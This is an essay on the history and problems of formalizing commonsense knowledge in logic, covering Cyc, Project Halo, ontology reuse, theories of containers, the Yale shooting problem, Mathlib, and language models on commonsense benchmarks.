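Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default, so the program collects arguments for and against each answer instead of looking for a proof. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, Fred, a Spaniard, probably does too. But Fred lives in Vitoria, where in this example most residents speak Basque at home. A third argument is that very few people anywhere speak Basque. Cyc ranks the argument about Vitoria highest because it is the most specific. Ranking by specificity is a sensible general policy, and it spares rule writers from ranking every pair of rules as they do in Rulelog. It doesn't help when neither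 argument is more specific, as with Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican.

Arguments made of defaults also get weaker as they get longer. Lenat and Marcus ask whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The answer needs six everyday rules:

```
a daughter is one of a person's children
people love their children
a first step is a significant achievement
someone who sees an event knows who did what
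an achievement by someone you love makes you happy
happy people smile
```

All six are very reliable, and so is the conclusion. But according to the paper, Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds. If each step holds in 99% of cases, independently of the others, all hundred hold in only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real steps aren't independent, and the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, but the trace of such an argument supports it much less than a proof of the same length would.

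### A theorem prover that nobody needed

Cyc's language, CycL, is at least as expressive as the logics in most textbooks. For example, it can represent what Iran wants the United States to believe. This expressiveness makes searching for proofs extremely slow. Cycorp dealt with this by writing special reasoning modules, 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One module balances chemical equations. Another handles relations like "is located in" by working out all the consequences in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of going from city to state to country to planet.

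Cyc's general theorem prover was meant to handle queries when no module applied. Lenat writes in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so Cycorp had switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

So the knowledge base alone was not enough. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly in a new application, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid the unnecessary steps, and often writes another module. The modules also affect the first of the four tests. Lenat and Marcus promise a complete trace of each argument that an auditor can read, with the source of every fact and rule, but they don't mention a small independent checker. A user therefore has to trust the code of whichever modules took part, whereas a Lean user can rely on the kernel.

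### What did Cyc deliver?

The best application in the 2023 paper is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Databases of patients' genomes contain many apparent links between mutations and diseases, most of them accidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one chain, a mutation affects a gene, the gene's protein affects a reaction, and some ten steps later the patient loses bone. Such a chain often predicts something else doctors can look for, such as slightly raised vitamin D. This is a good use of explicit reasons because the data can contradict them. The paper doesn't report how many chains passed this test.

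The paper gives no test scores for anything else either. It says that Cyc has engineering solutions for each of 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explanation, analogy and knowing its own limits. Lenat had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the paper also acknowledges that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, and that Cyc doesn't understand English well enough and is often too slow for conversation.

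The gap in Cyc's English is the most damaging of these. Lenat hoped in the 1980s that Cyc would soon know enough to learn the rest by reading, but reading could never replace the ontologists. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, has called the project a "catastrophic failure", partly because it couldn't grow by itself.

Another explanation for Cyc's small influence is that few outsiders could try it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc is a closed system. Cycorp had offered a free subset, OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017. By 2026, apparently no one had independently evaluated the full system, which makes both Domingos's verdict and Lenat's claims hard to test.

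### Three programs sit a chemistry exam

Outsiders once graded Cyc's work as part of Project Halo. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started the project in the early 2000s to build a program that could answer questions about much of science and explain its answers. For a pilot, Vulcan hired teams from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and SRI, a research institute in California. Each team had four months to formalize 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for university credit. The teams translated the questions into logic by hand, and a committee checked that the translations contained no hints.

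Three chemistry professors gave every answer one mark for correctness and another for its explanation. Most of the correctness marks were above 40%, which is about what the average pupil gets, and were better than Vulcan had privately expected.

| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from | A library of general concepts | Nothing | Part of Cyc |
| Correct in the multiple-choice section | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
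| Time for the whole exam | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as the others, but the extra knowledge brought no measurable advantage. Cyc lost some multiple-choice marks because it sometimes eliminated the answers it could refute and returned two that were left. It did slightly better than the others on the detailed calculations, but SRI's program clearly won the last section, which was meant to reward wider knowledge, including some common sense.

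All three programs got lower marks for their explanations than for their answers. Cyc generated its own English for every step, however trivial, and some of its explanations were over 16 pages long. The examiners rarely found a mistake in them but complained that the chemistry was buried under arithmetic. One examiner wrote that half a page was enough for any question on the exam. SRI's explanations were easier to understand and did best because its engineers had written a short text for each rule and chosen in advance which steps a chemist would want to see, and chemists had read the results.

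Some failures came from missing reasoning methods rather than missing facts. For example, one question asked for the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a large 3 in front of the formula. The programs had some of the relevant knowledge, but no method for comparing two things and reporting how they differ.

The work cost each team about $10,000 a page. At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, not including the cost of correcting the half of the answers that were wrong. Vulcan next tried to do without the logicians. *Project Halo Update* presents AURA, a system with which physicists, chemists and biologists could write the knowledge base themselves.

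### How much can a new project reuse?

Ken Barker, Bruce Porter and Peter Clark built SRI's library, the Component Library, and described it in 2001. It contains general entities, events and roles, each with axioms that a program can reason with. An expert is meant to build a new theory mostly by combining and specialising these components. In the chemistry project, the most useful part was the treatment of properties and values, such as density, duration and quantity, together with a method for converting units. The SRI team used less of the library than it had hoped, and Ontoprise, which used no library, got nearly the same marks.

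Researchers had tried to measure reuse a few years earlier, in a programme of the US defence agency DARPA. The programme aimed to assemble knowledge bases from a library of ready-made parts, a goal that Cohen, Schrag and colleagues (1998), in *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project*, called "not immediately achievable". Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, proposed measuring the rate of reuse as *k/n*, where *n* is the number of names for things and relations that a task needs, and *k* is the number of those names found in an existing knowledge base. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge help more than others.

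In *Using Prior Knowledge*, Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000) applied the measure to a knowledge base about international crises. They started from about 3,000 of Cyc's most general terms, which included 22% of the names they needed for statements about categories and relations and 29% of those they needed for if-then rules.

Reusing names provides much less than reusing a theory. The general terms the team reused came without if-then rules, so the team had to write all of those itself. In the first year, it took little more than the terms' names and descriptions. One test question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the Shah's reign. The team's formula describes an attack by Iran that uses a ballistic missile and begins after the Shah's reign. The relations for who did something, with what and when came from Cyc, while the team added ballistic missiles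 and the Shah's reign. This reuse was useful, but shared vocabulary didn't guarantee a correct translation, since the formula doesn't require the attack to happen in wartime.

The team had more trouble combining its work with that of colleagues at Stanford. Both groups needed to say that one party supports another's action, such as a terrorist attack. An engineer can treat "supporting a terrorist attack" as a kind of event or attach a relation called *supports* to any action. Neither is wrong, but rules written for one don't work with the other. The two groups met and chose the relation. Every such choice needs people who understand both theories, and Chaudhri and colleagues add that engineers prefer their own representations to someone else's.

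Reuse can still be worthwhile. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse* concludes that reuse was far from automatic but took less work than starting again, although this was the researchers' impression and they hadn't built a second version for comparison. In the forum discussion *The Best Reuse comes from Use*, foxvog (2023), a former Cycorp ontologist, says he found Cyc very reusable in later jobs at other organisations, though he adds that this may be because he already knew it so well.

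### A beetle under a cup

Large projects may fail because they put too little effort into each subject. Some researchers have therefore worked carefully on a single everyday subject. Davis and Marcus chose containers in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (2013), and published a fuller version with Noah Frazier-Logue in 2017.

One of their examples is a short story in which a beetle is crawling inside a cup. Wendy traps it by putting her hand over the top, carries the cup outside and dumps the beetle on the lawn. Readers understand that the cup and the hand together form a closed container, and that Wendy must have taken her hand away before the beetle could fall out. They don't need to know the shape of the cup or the path she took, and they would understand the story even if they thought a beetle was a kind of worm. The best argument for using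 logic here is that a set of axioms doesn't need all such details, whereas a computer simulation needs them before it can start.

The axioms have to be very abstract to cover even obvious cases. A lamp can't get out of a sealed box, water in a kettle with its lid on can only leave through the spout, and a ball in a walled area with one opening can only leave through that opening. To cover these cases with a single principle, Davis and Marcus define a container as a region of space that may move and change shape over time. Its boundary may be partly imaginary, such as an imagined cork in the kettle's spout.

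Davis and Marcus describe the result as piecemeal. Some axioms give necessary conditions for moving an object and others give sufficient conditions, but there is a gap between the two. The axioms fill most of the paper and support five sample inferences. Davis and Marcus ran one of the five in an automated theorem prover and proved the others by hand.

Ernest Davis also proposed a harder problem. A cook cracks an egg on the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the shell apart with her fingers, and lets the contents fall into the bowl. A theory should explain why this works and predict what happens if the bowl is upside down or made of paper, if the egg is hard-boiled, or if the cook tries the same thing with a coconut. Leora Morgenstern published a solution in 2001, with parts of general theories of containers and of cutting that she hoped others could reuse. The solution, which she called "mid-sized",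 needs dozens of axioms for this one problem.

One advantage of these theories over Cyc is that anyone can read all the axioms and object to them. They also make the scale of the task clearer. The smile example needed six rules, even with seeing, loving and achieving left undefined. When people define such notions too, formalizing a single scene can take a whole paper.

### The potato in the exhaust pipe

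Many of those axioms handle exceptions. The axiom *stays*, that whatever is inside a closed thing remains there, already needed a condition about the hole in Leo's box. Davis and Marcus also mention that water soaks through a paper bag, light passes through some walls, and a gorilla can break out of a balsa wood cage.

No list of the conditions an action needs to succeed is ever complete, which John McCarthy named the qualification problem. A boat can take you across a river if it has oars, doesn't leak, and isn't tied to the bank, but other things could still stop it. A car starts when you turn the key, unless there is a potato in its exhaust pipe. As in the Tweety example, a program would also have to prove every condition on the list before it could conclude that the action would succeed.

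McCarthy's remedy was a form of defeasible reasoning. An axiom says that a closed container keeps its contents unless something is abnormal about it, and the program assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this can go wrong in a very simple case, now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, things stay as they are, so a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive. There are two ways to tell the rest of the story with only one exception to the default:

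| | While waiting | After the shot | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The gun stays loaded | Fred is dead | Fred doesn't stay alive |
| Unintended | The gun somehow becomes unloaded | Fred is alive | The gun doesn't stay loaded |

Both have one abnormality, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them. It implies only that Fred died or the gun became unloaded, although any person would say that Fred died.

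### McDermott changes sides

McDermott had tried to formalize common sense in logic, but he gave up on it in his 1987 essay *A Critique of Pure Reason*. In it he criticized Patrick Hayes's plan for formalizing everyday physics, which was to write down what people know first and work out later how a program would use it.

McDermott argued that the plan makes sense only if much of ordinary thinking is deduction or close to it, which he thought was false. When Leo finds the box empty and guesses that it has a hole, his guess isn't a deduction, because someone could have stolen the lamp. Logics with defaults were meant to handle such inferences, but McDermott took the Yale shooting problem to suggest that people had to know the right answer first and then adjust the logic until it produced that answer. He also doubted that anyone can write down knowledge without an idea of the process that will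 use it.

The journal printed the essay with many replies. Defenders of logic can answer that axioms state what is true and leave open how a program should think. Leo's guess uses an ordinary axiom, "things fall through holes", to reason from the effect to a possible cause. Defenders were also right to expect progress on the technical problem. Within a few years, logicians had several methods that gave the intended answer about Fred. One was to require a cause for every change, so the gun stayed loaded because nothing had caused it to become unloaded.

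These solutions work best where the author can list everything that causes a change. Davis and Marcus couldn't use them in their theory of containers, because it deliberately leaves out most causes. They had to write the axioms about what stays the same by hand.

I think McDermott was wrong about the logic but largely right about the process. Cyc did what Hayes recommended and kept its knowledge in a neutral language, but it then needed 1,100 separate modules to use that knowledge. The chemistry programs had facts they couldn't use because they lacked a method. Knowledge written without a particular use in mind may still be true, but someone has to do more work before a program can apply it.

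### Why Mathlib kept growing

All of these projects struggled to share axioms, but Mathlib, the very large mathematical library for Lean, does it successfully. Volunteers started it in 2017. By 2025 it contained more than 200,000 theorems in nearly two million lines, written by over 500 people, and it has continued to grow. A newcomer who needs facts about prime numbers or matrices uses the ones already there.

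Mathlib takes work to maintain. *Growing Mathlib*, a 2025 paper by Anne Baanen and colleagues, describes how the maintainers try to avoid being overwhelmed. They keep old names working for a while after a change, run programs that detect common mistakes, reorganise files to shorten compilation, and sort the queue of contributions awaiting review. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, the community had to translate about a million lines, which it finished doing in 2023 with the help of a conversion program. Engineers of large software projects have ways to manage the same kinds of problem.

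A large library is possible in mathematics partly because mathematicians agree on what a group is, and if two of them prefer different definitions, they can prove the definitions equivalent. There is no such agreement about what counts as a container. A theorem about all prime numbers also has no exceptions, so it needs no qualifications, and nobody has to withdraw it when the library grows.

Mathlib's greatest advantage over large commonsense theories is that nearly everything in it rests on three axioms that come with Lean. Contributors add definitions and theorems, and Lean's kernel checks every proof. Commonsense theories grow mainly by adding axioms, because a fact like "barns have roofs" doesn't follow from anything more basic that a program could check. Any of Cyc's tens of millions of assertions could therefore be wrong independently of the others.

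For the same reason, repairs are easier in Mathlib. If a maintainer changes a definition, Lean rejects every proof that no longer works, and the error messages list what to fix. But if someone changes the axiom *stays*, all the old derivations may still go through, so that nobody notices a mistake until a customer receives an empty box. Cycorp had a tool that warned its ontologists when a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, but it could help only if the knowledge base already contained something that conflicted with the mistake.

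The comparison with Mathlib has limits. Mathlib's contributors also choose conventions that surprise outsiders, such as the one for the inverse of the zero matrix. And mathematicians had spent centuries agreeing on definitions before anyone formalized them, while commonsense ontologists have to agree on definitions and formalize them at the same time.

### Can language models write the axioms?

Cyc's builders spent most of their effort writing assertions, which language models can do very quickly. Lenat and Marcus suggested that a model could draft assertions for Cyc to correct. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question into CycL, about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. The result looked right at first, but it made the date the thing that touched the object, left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or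 the wrong number of arguments.

Models have improved greatly since then. In 2025 Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues tested three of them on writing ontologies in OWL. The models received short stories about what users need and 100 questions that the ontologies should be able to answer. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced drafts good enough for ontology engineers to work with and clearly did better than novices. The quality varied between attempts, and some mistakes were common. That model came out in 2024, so current ones probably do better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than an older model in the study of textbook mathematics described earlier.

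But these tests only measure translation, since someone had already decided what the formal statements should express. Someone writing a commonsense theory also has to find the facts. The closest large experiment to this predates those tests. In 2022, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write 6.5 million short statements about everyday life, such as why people do things and what happens next, and trained a second model to filter out bad ones. Human judges accepted about 96% of a sample from the strictest selection, which contained 2.5 million statements, compared with 87% of a similar collection written by people.

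So a language model can supply many everyday facts of good average quality. The statements were loose phrases, however, which a reader can accept as usually true but a prover would treat as always true. If 4% of 2.5 million axioms are bad, that is 100,000 bad axioms, and in ordinary logic a single axiom that contradicts the rest makes every statement provable. The damage would be smaller in a system like Cyc, where bad assertions would only produce bad arguments.

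Checking the axioms then takes the most work. A person who spent one minute on each of ten million axioms would need about 83 years, working full time. That is far less than 2,000, but a minute is too short to notice that *stays* doesn't account for holes. The language model could do the checking, probably well, since the task is to find exceptions and today's models can list a great many. The premises would then be only as well grounded as the model's judgement. A proof built on them could still be checked, and a person could inspect any axiom that mattered for a decision.

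Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which a model writes a theory of thousands of commonsense axioms and a prover uses it to answer new questions. Until someone tries this, it is unclear whether the model's drafts would fit together any better than those of SRI and Stanford did.

### Common sense without a theory

Meanwhile, language models have become good at commonsense tests without any such theory. In the best-known test, which resembles Cycorp's sentences about the barn, a program must decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such questions in 2011 as a challenge, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, because he thought a program would need real knowledge to answer them. The best entry in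 a 2016 competition got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. By 2019 a language model was right about 90% of the time. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern, who had all written commonsense theories by hand, later helped write a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

The same happened on other tests. HellaSwag tests whether a system can predict how a description of an everyday scene continues. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on it, which is about what people score.

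High scores on these tests can overstate a model's common sense. A 2025 study of HellaSwag by Pavel Chizhov and colleagues found ungrammatical questions and items with several equally good answers. When they replaced the question with meaningless text, more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same, so the models were often choosing by the wording of the answers. Many models may also have seen the questions in training.

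SimpleBench is meant to avoid this with private questions that contain a trap, such as a puzzle that looks like arithmetic but depends on ice cubes melting in a hot pan. People without special training averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview got about 42% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 76% in November 2025. At that pace, models released in 2026 may well have reached the human average.

Two of the examples that Lenat and Marcus used against ChatGPT in 2023 are similarly dated. ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. It also failed on a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Current models seldom make such mistakes, but when they do, they contain no equivalent of *stays* that anyone could find and correct.
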